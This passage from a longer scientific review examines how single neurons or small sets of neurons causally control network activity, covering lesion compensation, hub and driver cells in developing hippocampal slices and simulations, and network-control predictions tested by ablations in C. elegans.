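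Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016) showed in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* that networks in which inhibition closely cancels excitation can compensate for lost neurons instantly, without learning. Suppose ten neurons together represent a signal of 100 by each firing 10 times per second, and inhibit one another so that they don't overshoot. If two die, the other eight receive less inhibition and speed up to 12.5 times per second, which restores the total to 100. If no neuron can fire more than 20 times per second, this works as long as at least five are left. Barrett and colleagues call such a limit the recovery boundary, beyond which excitation and inhibition no longer balance. In the simulations of *Learning to represent signals spike by spike*, this rebalancing likewise happened before any connections changed, and some surviving neurons began responding to stimuli that the dead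 ones had covered.

Recovery in animals can take minutes or months. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*) inactivated an area of the parietal cortex on one side of the brain in four monkeys, which biased their decisions. The bias faded over about 30 minutes, although the neurons remained silenced. It was also smaller in later sessions, so an average over many sessions could miss much of the effect. In zebra finches, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit needed for singing. The song was badly disrupted for about two months and then recovered.

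### Reading a null result

When silencing a unit has no effect, the unit may be irrelevant, other units may already be doing the same job, or the network may have compensated. A displacement score of zero in Hawes and Nolan's network has the same ambiguity. Further tests can separate these explanations:

| Test | Irrelevant unit | Redundant unit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence possible substitutes as well | no added effect | behaviour fails | behaviour fails |
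| Measure behaviour from the first moment | no effect | no effect | brief effect, unless compensation is instant |
| Record the other units | little change | little change | substitutes change their activity |
| Prevent learning during the silencing | no effect | no effect | lasting effect, if recovery needs learning |

The most direct way to test whether units substitute for each other is to silence them together, but the experimenter has to include the right ones. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that mice could still discriminate between stimuli when the researchers silenced either of two motor areas during a delay. Silencing both generally had stronger effects than silencing one, even with weaker laser light. This shows that the pair matters but, as the study points out, doesn't distinguish redundancy from rapid compensation.

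Cutting the connection between two regions can show whether one helps the other recover or only holds a spare copy of the same information. The BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme, describes an experiment on two brain regions that plan movements. After researchers disconnected the regions and disrupted one, it could not recover, even though the other was undisturbed. Recovery therefore requires communication between the two, so the intact region must do more than carry a spare copy of the plan.

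Neurons outside the known circuit can also act as substitutes. *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit* found that, after a lesion in a mollusc species, behaviour recovered further in animals that recruited more additional neurons. These differences between individuals were not apparent before the injury, so recordings from healthy animals might not reveal which neurons to silence.

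The existing lesion results settle much of the question for the timing network. Its units can't influence one another, and it was not retrained after the lesions, so neither kind of compensation is possible. The fastest units seem largely irrelevant to the task, since removing about 20 of them does little harm. The slowest are redundant, because removing one barely affects performance but removing several greatly reduces it. If the units were less orderly, an experimenter would have to test many more combinations, for instance by sampling them and computing Shapley values.

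A successful intervention does not show that the units changed are the only ones that could have produced the effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated this in three small language models. These are transformers, so the result is only a reason to run the same test on recurrent networks. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they have when the model answers only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Between one and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model and the question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set worked, two subsets with no neuron in common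 could each change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its original answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz searched only within the 12 selected neurons, so the models may contain other sets that work.

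## Single cells that control population bursts in the hippocampus and in its simulation

The 50-unit timing network can lose any one unit without a significant loss of accuracy, but a single cell can matter far more in the young hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. During the first week after birth, neurons in the hippocampus fire sparsely for seconds at a time, and then many fire together in a burst. Bonifazi, Goldin and colleagues (2009), in *GABAergic Hub Neurons Orchestrate Synchrony in Developing Hippocampal Networks*, found cells that could change the rate of these bursts, or stop them, when stimulated one at a time. Later simulations showed how one cell can have so much influence, although their influential cells differ from the real ones in an important way.

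### Mapping a slice during the experiment

Neuroscientists call these bursts giant depolarizing potentials. *Early Correlated Network Activity in the Hippocampus* (Griguoli and Cherubini, 2017) describes them as a primitive form of synchrony that precedes the brain's more organized rhythms. The bursts depend on the fact that GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter of the adult brain, excites young neurons. Cells that release GABA can therefore help start a burst. *Regional heterogeneity of early GABAergic interneuron excitation in vivo* (Bertram, 2019) discusses evidence that GABA also excites young neurons in the hippocampus of living animals, though in some other brain regions it is inhibitory even at this age.

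Bonifazi and colleagues cut slices of hippocampus from rats and mice that were 5 to 7 days old, loaded the neurons with a dye that reveals when they fire, and filmed them for up to ten minutes. Software then compared every pair of neurons and drew a link from neuron A to neuron B if B repeatedly started firing within 800 milliseconds after A. It ignored pairs that fired at the same moment, because nearly all the neurons fire during bursts and would otherwise all be linked. A link therefore mostly means that A joins the bursts earlier than B, whether or not a synapse connects them.

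The analysis took about 20 minutes, so the team could identify the neurons with the most links, called functional hubs, while the slice was still alive. In 41 of 45 slices, the number of outgoing links per neuron followed a power law, in which most neurons have few links and a small minority have very many.

The team recorded from 142 neurons with an electrode and kept 45 for analysis. They most often excluded a neuron because its fluorescence no longer changed once the electrode was attached. In most stimulation experiments, a neuron had three minutes of rest, three of stimulation and three of recovery. The stimulation was either a steady current or a 200-millisecond pulse every 5 to 10 seconds.

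Stimulating some hubs made the bursts more frequent, and stimulating others made them rarer. In one case, depolarizing a hub with a steady current stopped the bursts until the current ended, although the other neurons kept firing individually at their usual level.

The controls were pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the hippocampus. Stimulating them had no significant effect on the bursts, even when they had many functional links. Bonifazi and colleagues compared the neurons each cell was functionally linked to with the neurons that responded when it was stimulated. The two groups overlapped by 53% for a GABA-releasing hub but by only 10% for a well-linked pyramidal cell. Like unit L in the four-unit example, the pyramidal cell fired early in the bursts without driving most of the neurons that fired after it. The effective hubs were GABA-releasing cells with widespread axons,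 the fibres that carry a neuron's output, so they were probably structural hubs as well as functional ones.

### Choosing cells by their date of birth

Many hub cells are among the first GABA-releasing neurons to form in the embryo. Picardo, Guigue and colleagues (2011) found in *Pioneer GABA Cells Comprise a Subpopulation of Hub Neurons in the Developing Hippocampus* that these cells survive into adulthood, when they carry the markers of neurons with long-range connections. Researchers can therefore pick out likely hubs without first recording the network.

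Bocchio, Gouny and colleagues (2020), in *Hippocampal hub neurons maintain distinct connectivity throughout their lifetime*, genetically marked early-born cells in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, labelling only about 1% of the GABA-releasing neurons. The marked cells did not take up the dye, so the team could not compute their functional links and tested only birth date.

They recorded from 65 early-born cells and 17 controls, which were randomly chosen and probably also GABA-releasing. Only 14 of the 82 slices produced bursts, which left six early-born cells and eight controls:

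| Effect of stimulation | Early-born cells | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts became rarer | 2 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Bursts became more frequent | 1 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Bursts tended to start at a fixed delay after the pulse | 6 of 6 | 1 of 8 |

Bocchio and colleagues report p = 0.0014 for the difference in the share of cells with any effect. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives about 0.005, which is still convincing. It gives 0.055 for burst rate alone, so the evidence comes mainly from timing.

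The delay averaged 2.2 seconds, while a signal takes only a few milliseconds to cross a synapse. The slices also burst only about once a minute, and the pulses came every 2.5 to 10 seconds, so most pulses can't have been followed by a burst of their own. The early-born cells therefore seem to influence when a burst happens, but they can't set one off with every pulse.

The role of these cells later in life is less clear. In adult mice they are active during running and have many functional links, but, as the pyramidal cells show, such links do not prove influence. Bocchio, Vorobyev and colleagues (2024), in *Functional networks of inhibitory neurons orchestrate synchrony in the hippocampus*, suggest that hippocampal interneurons may act together as well as have separate roles.

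### A network with fatiguing synapses

Slices don't reveal how one cell gains its influence, because their wiring is mostly unknown. Luccioli and colleagues, whose team included Bonifazi, therefore simulated a network of 100 neurons in which they could delete and stimulate every neuron in turn. All the neurons are excitatory, to imitate the early stage when GABA excites. Each connects to about ten others, and its voltage $V$ follows

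$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -V + I_{syn} + I_b$$

Here $\tau$ is 30 milliseconds, $I_{syn}$ is the input from other neurons, and $I_b$ is a constant that sets the neuron's excitability. When $V$ reaches 15 millivolts (mV), the neuron fires and $V$ drops to 13.5. Without input, $V$ drifts towards $I_b$, so a neuron fires by itself only if its $I_b$ is above 15. It then fires regularly, with period

$$T = \tau \ln\frac{I_b - 13.5}{I_b - 15}$$

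Only ten of the 100 neurons are in this group. The rest lie at or slightly below the threshold and need a push.

The synapses weaken with use. On average, each spike uses half of a synapse's available transmitter, and the supply recovers with a time constant of 800 milliseconds. With these values, the synapses of a neuron that fires steadily 6 times per second have about 32% of their full supply before each spike, and those of a neuron that fires 36 times per second have about 7%.

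Synaptic fatigue produces the bursts. When the synapses have recovered, a few spikes can set off a burst in which more than 80% of the neurons fire within about 30 milliseconds. The burst exhausts the synapses, and the network stays quiet until they recover. In the main version of the network, a burst occurs every 586 milliseconds on average.

### Two wiring rules

In a developing brain, young and mature neurons are present side by side. The young ones are more excitable, and the mature ones have more connections. Luccioli and colleagues translated this into two rules. Under the degree rule, neurons with many incoming connections also have many outgoing ones. Under the excitability rule, neurons with more connections in total are less excitable. The team also tried the reverse of the excitability rule, and counted the bursts while one neuron was missing or received a constant current:

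| Wiring | Deleting one neuron | Stimulating one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Random | changes burst rate by 10–15% at most | by about 20% at most |
| Degree rule only | by 20–30% at most | by 20–30% at most |
| Excitability rule only | two neurons halve the rate | one of the same two roughly halves it |
| Reversed excitability rule, with or without the degree rule | by 20–30% at most | by 20–30% at most |
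| Degree rule and excitability rule | four neurons stop the bursts | three of the same four stop them |

With both rules, deleting any one of five other neurons reduced the rate by 30–40%. The intact network bursts about 140 times in 84 seconds, the length of each test, so the absence of bursts after four of the deletions can't be chance.

The random network is vulnerable too. Luccioli and colleagues cite earlier work on a similar network, in which removing a pool of 30 neurons, about 8% of the excitatory ones, stopped the bursts. In that network, many neurons help start the bursts, and none of them fires before every burst. Under the two rules, starting a burst depends on a few cells instead.

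Luccioli and colleagues note that a network becomes more cooperative, and less sensitive to any one cell, when it has more connections or more neurons that fire by themselves. They don't explain in detail why both rules are necessary. A likely reason is that the model divides a neuron's input by its number of incoming connections, so one spike has four times as much effect on a neuron with 5 inputs as on one with 20. The degree rule ensures that neurons with few connections in total have few inputs, and the excitability rule puts them close to the threshold, so a single input can determine when they fire.

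The comparison's one flaw is that whenever the team applied the degree rule, they also added four structural hubs with more than 50 connections each. The network with both rules therefore differs in two respects from the one with only the excitability rule. The added hubs probably aren't the cause, since deleting one of them did almost nothing, but testing a network with both rules and no added hubs would settle the question.

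The four critical neurons (c0 to c3) had fewer than 16 connections each, compared with an average of 23, but each reliably fired before 83 to 90 of the other 99 neurons. Functional links identified the critical neurons much better than connection counts did, because the excitability rule keeps the structural hubs far below threshold. Three of the four critical neurons were among the four neurons with the most functional links.

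### The sequence that ignites a burst

Every burst in this network begins with the same four neurons firing in the same order:

| Neuron | $I_b$ (mV) | What makes it fire | Delay after the previous neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | 15.07 | fires by itself | – |
| c1 | 14.99 | a spike from c0 | 3.9 ms |
| c2 | 15.30 | fires by itself | 9.6 ms |
| c3 | 14.89 | spikes from c1 and c2 | 3.3 ms |

Neuron c3 acts as an AND gate with a time limit. It fires only if c1 has fired and c2 follows at the right moment, and its spike then sets off the avalanche. Each of the four neurons is necessary because deleting any one of them breaks this chain.

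No synapse connects c0 and c2, so nothing coordinates their firing. By the formula above, c0 alone would fire every 93 milliseconds and c2 every 54. A burst can start only when c2 happens to fire about 14 milliseconds after c0. In the recordings, the delay between them varied from almost zero to 100 milliseconds, and most failures to start a burst occurred because c2 fired at the wrong time.

A burst also requires the synapse from c0 to c1 to have recovered from fatigue. Right after a burst, this synapse is nearly exhausted, so c1 responds too late and no new burst starts, even if c2 happens to fire at the right moment. Once the synapse has recovered, c1 follows c0 reliably, and a burst depends only on when c2 happens to fire. The start of a burst therefore looks random although the model contains no noise. In the network of Torre and colleagues, by contrast, random input determines when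 the switches occur.

The same kind of group appeared in the five other networks that the team built with both rules, though not always with four members. *Functional Cliques in Developmentally Correlated Neural Networks* (2016) describes a group of three in which only the leader fires by itself, and it then recruits the other two. The original network also stayed sensitive to single neurons when the team raised the connection probability from 10% to as much as 50%, or doubled the share of neurons that fire by themselves.

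### Why stimulating a critical neuron can stop the bursts

Raising the excitability of c1, c2 or c3 by only 0.1 to 0.3 mV was enough to silence the network, even though these neurons help to start bursts. In the main stimulation test, a current of 15.90 mV made the stimulated neuron fire about 36 times per second, faster than any neuron does in the undisturbed network.

Luccioli and colleagues concluded that timing matters as well as synaptic fatigue. A neuron that fires this fast exhausts its outgoing synapses, so if fatigue were the whole explanation, stimulating the neuron would amount to deleting it. But the same current exhausted the synapses of c0 just as much and reduced the burst rate by only about 40%. Fatigue also increases smoothly with the current, whereas the effect of stimulating c0 appeared and disappeared within narrow ranges of current.

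When c1 or c3 was stimulated, the bursts stopped once the current exceeded 15.07 mV, the excitability of c0. Above this value, the stimulated neuron fires faster than c0 and no longer follows it, which breaks the sequence.

For c0 itself, the outcome depends on how its rhythm fits that of c2. Suppose that c2 first fires 30 milliseconds after c0, and that a burst needs a delay between 10 and 18 milliseconds. The delays from successive spikes of c0 to the next spike of c2 are then:

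| Spike of c0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c0 fires every 93 ms | 30 | 45 | 6 | 21 | 36 | 51 | **12** |
| c0 fires every 54 ms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When c0 fires at its natural rate, the delay varies from spike to spike and reaches a suitable value at the seventh spike. If a current makes c0 fire exactly as often as c2, the delay never changes and the burst never occurs. The same happens if one period is exactly twice the other. With a ratio such as 2/3, the delay cycles through a few values, all of which may be unsuitable.

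A locked pair that started with a suitable delay would in principle keep producing bursts. But each burst makes most of the network fire, which probably disturbs the rhythm of c0 and c2, while a missed burst leaves their rhythm unchanged. An unsuitable delay should therefore last longer than a suitable one.

The simulation supports this account. As the team increased the current into c0, the number of bursts fell sharply at 11 values of the current. At nine of these, the ratio of the two periods was close to a ratio of small whole numbers, including 2, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A match with a fraction like 8/5 is weak evidence, because most numbers are close to some such fraction, but the simplest ratios are hard to explain otherwise.

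Luccioli and colleagues then reduced the network of 100 neurons to two independent clocks with the periods of c0 and c2. In this model, a burst can occur whenever c2 fires 10 to 18 milliseconds after c0, with a probability that falls as the current to c0 increases. The model reproduced eight of the 11 drops, missing those at 8/5 and at the two ratios that matched no simple fraction. It therefore accounts for much of the network's response to stimulating c0, but it takes the 10-to-18-millisecond window from the full simulation and doesn't explain why the window falls there.

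### How far the simulation explains the slices

Stimulating one functional hub can stop the bursts in both the simulation and the slices, but the hubs are wired differently. Bonifazi and colleagues' cells have unusually widespread axons, and the early-born cells of Bocchio and colleagues also had significantly longer axons than the controls. The simulated critical neurons have few connections, as a direct result of the excitability rule.

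Luccioli and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two. In a real brain, young neurons may rarely connect to one another, so signals between them would have to pass through a mature, well-connected cell, making a structural hub part of the chain. This is plausible, but the 2014 model contains no such cell, so it shows only that precise timing can give single neurons great influence, not that it does so in the hippocampus.

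A direct test would be to drive a suspected leader at many rates and look for narrow ranges in which the bursts disappear. Luccioli and colleagues proposed this test in cultured networks, where neurons are easier to reach. Kobayashi, Shimba and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing single-neuron and network-activity interaction by combining high-density microelectrode array and optogenetics*, have since recorded a leader neuron in cultured rat cortex whose rapid firing started a spontaneous network burst. This supports the idea of leaders, but locking between two independent leaders is a more specific prediction.

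### Influential cells that recordings would miss

In the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus, some cells with few functional links can also change the burst rate. Luccioli, Angulo-Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling driver cells in developing neuronal networks*, call any cell that can do this by itself a driver. They stimulated cells in slices of young mouse brain with pulses for two minutes:

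| Stimulated cell | Pulses per second | Time between bursts before | Time between bursts during stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to 7% of neurons | 0.33 | 4.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Linked to 8% of neurons | 0.14 | 7.8 s | 14 s |
| Silent cell with no links | 0.33 | 6.1 s | 5.1 s |
| The same silent cell | 1 | 5.4 s | 6.7 s |

The silent cell sped up the bursts at one pulse rate and slowed them at another. In a larger set of drivers, the team found no consistent relation between pulse rate and whether the bursts sped up or slowed down. The effect probably depends on which cells the driver connects to.

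To investigate this, they made ten of the simulated network's 100 neurons inhibitory and kept only the excitability rule. Deleting any one of four neurons stopped the bursts, and deleting either of two others cut the burst rate by 60%. These six had few connections and many functional links, like the critical neurons of 2014. But they were spread among the 16 neurons with the most functional links, and the other ten were not critical.

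Stimulation revealed 18 drivers that the deletions had missed. They fired rarely or never, had few functional links, and had more connections than the six critical neurons. Removing them made little difference because they play no part in starting ordinary bursts. Most connect to the critical neurons directly or through one other driver, so injecting extra current into them can disturb the sequence. As with unit R in the four-unit network, the effect of forcing such a cell to fire doesn't show its normal role.

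One of the four neurons whose deletion stopped the bursts is inhibitory, which seems paradoxical. It restrains the two neurons that fire last in the sequence. Without it, these two fire so often that their synapses never recover to the level a burst requires, about 79% of full strength for one and 67% for the other. The correct sequence is necessary for a burst but not sufficient, because even in the intact network it often occurs before the synapses have recovered enough, and the burst fails. There were about two such failures for every three full bursts.

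The model also reproduces the finding that stimulating a single cell can make bursts more or less frequent. One silent excitatory driver reaches the critical neurons by two routes. It excites the inhibitory neuron that restrains the end of the sequence through another driver, and it connects directly to the last neuron in the sequence, which can increase the burst rate when stimulated. Stimulating the first driver with a current of 15.42 mV made bursts more frequent, while 15.9 mV made them rarer. Testing only one of these currents would have revealed only one of the effects.

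Four of the 18 drivers work differently. They are silent, well-connected neurons that only increase the burst rate, by about 50%, without changing how the critical neurons fire. By exciting many cells at once, they allow bursts to start even when the synapses have not fully recovered. The team had no examples of this type from the slices, so this type remains a prediction.

To check that these results weren't specific to one network, the team generated 15 networks from the same rules. Six never burst or burst too rarely to test. Of the other nine, eight had between two and eight critical neurons, as well as drivers that only stimulation revealed. The ninth had one critical neuron and one such driver.

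The set of critical neurons can also change. The team again deleted each neuron in turn while stimulating one of the silent drivers at various strengths. At higher currents, some of the six were no longer needed, and in some cases new neurons became critical. The neuron that normally leads the sequence was mostly dispensable, because the stimulated driver had taken over one of its followers. Deleting every neuron in turn therefore identifies the causal hubs only under the conditions tested.

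## The worm C. elegans: predicting critical neurons from a complete wiring diagram

Luccioli and colleagues found critical neurons by deleting every cell of a simulated network in turn, which would take years of work in a living animal. A reliable prediction from the wiring would show which few cells to test. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best animal for trying this. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, each with its own name, and microscopists have traced nearly all of their connections. (Most neurons come in pairs, so AVAL and AVAR are the left and right members of the class AVA.)

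One group used this diagram to calculate which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles, and then killed some of those neurons with a laser. Others started from the hubs and found that inhibiting several of these well-connected neurons disrupts activity across the worm's brain. But when researchers stimulated neurons one at a time, the neurons with the most links measured this way were mostly not the ones with the most connections in the diagram.

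### Why one signal cannot steer two outputs

Control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, studies whether outside signals can bring a system into any desired state. Its basic model is linear:

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

Here $x$ lists the activities of the $N$ nodes and $\dot{x}$ their rates of change. The matrix $A$ holds the connection strengths, $u$ the outside signals, and $B$ shows which nodes receive them. The system is controllable if some choice of signals can take it from any state to any other. According to a condition that Rudolf Kalman published in the 1960s, this is the case exactly when the matrix

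$$[\,B,\; AB,\; A^2B,\; \dots,\; A^{N-1}B\,]$$

has rank $N$. The columns of $B$ are the directions in which the signals push the system directly, those of $AB$ the directions in which they push it through one connection, and so on. The rank is the number of independent directions among them.

Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017), in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, illustrate the condition with three nodes. Node 1 receives a signal and drives nodes 2 and 3. If the two connections have strengths 1 and 2, then

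$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the rank is 2. Starting from rest, node 3 always moves twice as far as node 2. The signal can bring the three activities to (5, 3, 6) but never to (5, 3, 7). Node 1 has the most outgoing connections and influences every other node, but it can steer the network in only two of its three dimensions. A second signal, applied to node 2 or node 3, makes the whole network controllable.

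Changing the connection strengths doesn't help, as long as neither is zero. Node 3 may then move 5 times as far as node 2, or half as far, but the ratio is fixed for any given strengths. Engineers call a network structurally controllable if it is controllable for nearly all values of its weights, so structural controllability can be determined from a list of the connections alone. Nodes that need their own signal are called driver nodes. Luccioli and colleagues use "driver" differently, for a cell that can change the burst rate by itself.

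Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási showed in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011) how to find the smallest set of driver nodes in a large network, and found that these nodes tend not to be hubs. In their method, each node can control at most one of the nodes it connects to. Any node left without a controller is a driver node and needs its own signal. A node with many incoming connections usually has a controller among the nodes that connect to it. Suppose one hub drives ten other nodes that have no other connections. The hub can control only one of them, so the other nine need their own signals. The hub also needs one, because nothing drives it. Nine of the ten driver nodes therefore have a single connection.

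An experimenter must send a signal into each driver node to control the whole network, but a driver node isn't necessarily a causal hub. In the example, silencing the hub affects ten nodes, while silencing any other driver node affects only that node.

### What the linear model leaves out

Neurons respond nonlinearly, so results about the linear model may not apply to them. Yan and colleagues argue that the nonlinearity matters for determining how to control the muscles, but not for finding which neurons are necessary. If the linear approximation is controllable along some course of activity, the nonlinear system is controllable along it too.

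By this theorem, control in the linear model implies control in the real system. Predicting a defect from a lesion requires a different implication, that a loss of control in the linear model means a loss in the real system, and this is not always true. Suppose node 2 still accumulates the activity $x_1$ of node 1, but node 3 accumulates $x_1 + x_1^3$. Near rest the cube is negligible, so in the linear approximation both nodes always change by the same amount. If node 1 is held at 2 for one unit of time and then at −1 for two, node 2 gains 2 and loses 2, so it returns to where it started. Node 3 gains 10 and loses 4, so it ends up at 6. Node 1 can therefore change node 3 with no net change in node 2, which is impossible in the linear model.

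The three-node result also assumes that nodes 2 and 3 behave alike when left alone. If their activities decay at rates $d_2$ and $d_3$, the third column of the matrix becomes $(0, -d_2, -2d_3)$, and the rank rises to 3 whenever the rates differ. More generally, if each node's decay rate can take any value independently, a linear network is structurally controllable as long as signals can reach every node. Yan and colleagues found that no ablation of a single class of neurons cuts the muscles off from the touch neurons. With free decay rates, no such ablation would reduce control, so the predictions of critical neurons depend on treating the cells' own dynamics as alike. That assumption may still be a sensible approximation, since it takes very strong signals to drive two nodes apart if their decay rates are nearly equal.

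The model also can't represent a change of state, such as a switch from crawling forwards to crawling backwards, because it describes small departures from one resting point and contains no second lasting state. It therefore can't predict which neurons trigger such a switch, only which ones help the worm to move its muscles independently of one another.

### Scoring a lesion by the muscles it frees from control

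A light touch near the head makes the worm crawl backwards, and a touch near the tail makes it crawl forwards. Yan and colleagues treated the touch neurons (ALML, ALMR and AVM at the front, PLML and PLMR at the back) as inputs and 95 muscle cells as outputs. A network of 279 neurons links the two through 2,194 one-way synaptic connections and through gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts that work in both directions. The team then calculated how many muscles the touch neurons could control independently.

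Even in the intact worm the answer is 89 of 95. The team removed each of the 103 classes of neurons from the diagram and called a class essential if the number fell. Nine classes were essential. Because the calculation lets the motor neurons take on any activity, however unrealistic, the team repeated it with the motor neurons instead of the muscles as the outputs. This added three classes and brought the total to 12:

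| Outputs to be controlled | Essential classes | Known effect of killing them |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles | DA, DB | loss of backward or forward crawling |
| | DD, AVA | uncoordinated movement |
| | VA, VB, VD, AS | probably loss of crawling |
| | PDB | unknown before this study |
| Motor neurons | AVA, AVB | uncoordinated movement |
| | AVD, PVC | loss of the response to touch |

The agreement with earlier experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because seven of the 12 predicted classes are the major classes of motor neurons, and anyone would expect neurons that drive the body muscles to matter for movement. The calculation for muscles also missed AVB, AVD and PVC, although biologists already knew that killing these cells severely disrupts movement. PDB is a better test because nobody had studied its function.

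PDB connects directly to two muscles near the tail. It belongs to a group of five motor neurons that pass independent signals to seven muscles, and five signals can control at most five muscles independently. Without PDB, the touch signals still reach all seven muscles through the other four neurons, but only four muscles can be controlled independently. Counting connections or tracing paths would not have identified PDB as critical.

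The same reasoning can distinguish neurons within a class. The six DD neurons relax the muscles on the worm's back and seem to have similar wiring. DD04, DD05 and DD06 belong to a set of 13 neurons that serve 15 muscles, so losing any one of them reduces the number of controllable muscles from 13 to 12. DD01, DD02 and DD03 belong to a set of 27 neurons that serve 16 muscles, so losing one leaves 26 neurons, still more than enough for the 16 muscles.

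Yan and colleagues tested how sensitive their predictions were to errors in the wiring diagram by randomly deleting weak connections, adding new ones or rewiring existing ones. The predictions for PDB and the seven motor classes still held with as many as 100 connections changed. The least robust prediction was for AVA, one of the best-connected classes in the worm.

### Killing single motor neurons

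To test the predictions, the team killed one neuron per worm by focusing a laser on its nucleus at a larval stage, then filmed the adult crawling on food for 15 minutes. *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons* (Chew, Walker and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure in detail. Control worms went through the same anaesthesia and mounting without the laser, and the team always filmed them alongside the worms that had lost a neuron. Software broke down each posture into a few basic shapes called eigenworms. The first captures large bends of the body, and the fourth small movements of the head and tail.

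| Neuron killed | Predicted loss of control | Worms ablated | Control worms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | yes | 43 | 35 | more deep bends towards the back |
| DD02 | no | 52 | 58 | no significant change |
| DD03 | no | 21 | 23 | no significant change |
| DD04 | yes | 18 | 23 | less tail movement when crawling forwards |
| DD05 | yes | 48 | 58 | less tail movement when crawling forwards |

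All five predictions were correct. If each had been a coin toss, this would happen once in 32 attempts.

The effect of PDB is clearest in omega turns, in which the worm bends so far that its body resembles the Greek letter. Control worms made 81.9% of these turns towards the belly, compared with 63.8% for worms without PDB (P < 0.0005). The defect is limited, because worms without PDB still crawl and turn, and make most of their omega turns towards the belly.

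The P value is probably too low. The test used more than 125 observations, but there were only 78 worms, so it must have counted turns, and turns by the same worm are not independent. The differences in the first eigenworm were weaker, with P values between 0.015 and 0.043. The software calculates 702 features for each film, and about 35 of them would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. A chance result is less likely because the team had chosen to focus on the eigenworms and ran the PDB experiment twice.

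For the DD neurons, the P values were between 0.0008 and 0.03. DD02 and DD03 are good controls because they belong to the same class and the worms had the same surgery. But DD neurons are numbered from head to tail, so the much simpler rule that a motor neuron affects nearby muscles also predicts that killing DD04 or DD05 would affect the tail. That rule doesn't explain why killing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect anywhere, which is the more distinctive part of the prediction. Comparing worms without DD05 directly with worms without DD02 would be a stricter test than comparing each group with its controls.

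The theory's predictions were about the response to touch, with signals entering through the touch neurons, but the tests filmed worms moving spontaneously. Removing a motor neuron would probably affect both behaviors, because all commands to the muscles pass through the motor neurons, but removing a neuron further from the muscles could easily affect them differently.

### Pairs that matter only together

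*Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2020) extended the calculation to individual neurons and their combinations. Removing any one of 20 of the 279 neurons reduced the number of controllable muscles. Of the 38,781 possible pairs, 5,428 reduced control when removed. Only 57 of those consisted of two neurons that did not reduce control when removed alone, not counting the trivial case of removing both rear touch neurons.

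One such pair is VA09 and VA10. They are among only four neurons that connect to two particular muscles, and those four probably carry three independent signals. Removing either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals, enough to control both muscles, but removing both probably leaves only one. Of 3,580,779 triplets, only 46 reduced control when all three neurons were removed but not when any one or two of them were. Removing another 1,381 triplets reduced control more than the effects of their single neurons and pairs would predict.

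If these predictions are right, lesioning neurons one at a time would miss surprisingly little in this network. But removing a single neuron never takes away the worm's control of more than one muscle, so all 20 essential neurons get the same score. The measure separates essential neurons from the rest but can't rank the essential ones, so it could not pick out a causal hub.

Real ablations have also shown that some neurons can compensate for the loss of others, which the muscle count doesn't capture. Towlson and Barabási cite early work by Martin Chalfie and colleagues, who found that worms can still crawl backwards if either AVA or AVD is killed, but not if both are. These two neuron classes are among the best connected in the worm, and they appear to be partly redundant.

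### The rich club

Highly connected nodes form a rich club if they are also more densely connected to one another than one would expect from their numbers of connections. To look for one, researchers take the $N_k$ nodes with more than $k$ connections, count the directed connections $E_k$ among them, and calculate

$$\phi(k) = \frac{E_k}{N_k(N_k - 1)}$$

The rich-club coefficient is the share of possible connections among highly connected neurons that exist. Eleven neurons, for instance, have 110 possible connections among them, counting each direction separately. Researchers divide the coefficient by its average in randomly rewired networks, and a ratio clearly above 1 indicates a rich club.

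In 2013 Emma Towlson and colleagues found a rich club of 11 neurons in the worm. *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* lists them as the pairs AVA, AVB, AVD, AVE and PVC, and the single neuron DVA. They make up about 4% of the worm's neurons but take part in 52% of the connections between modules. The five pairs are the command interneurons, which lie between the senses and the motor neurons and influence whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards.

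The activity of these cells changes when the worm's state does. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2026) describes recordings from immobilised worms in which AVA, AVE, AVD and several other neurons switched together between low and high activity, while AVB switched in the opposite direction. These transitions typically happened three or four times in 12 minutes. In earlier recordings, similar transitions accompanied spontaneous reversals. The rich club therefore includes cells that look like the state-holding units A and B in the four-unit network, but the recordings don't show whether any of them causes the switch.

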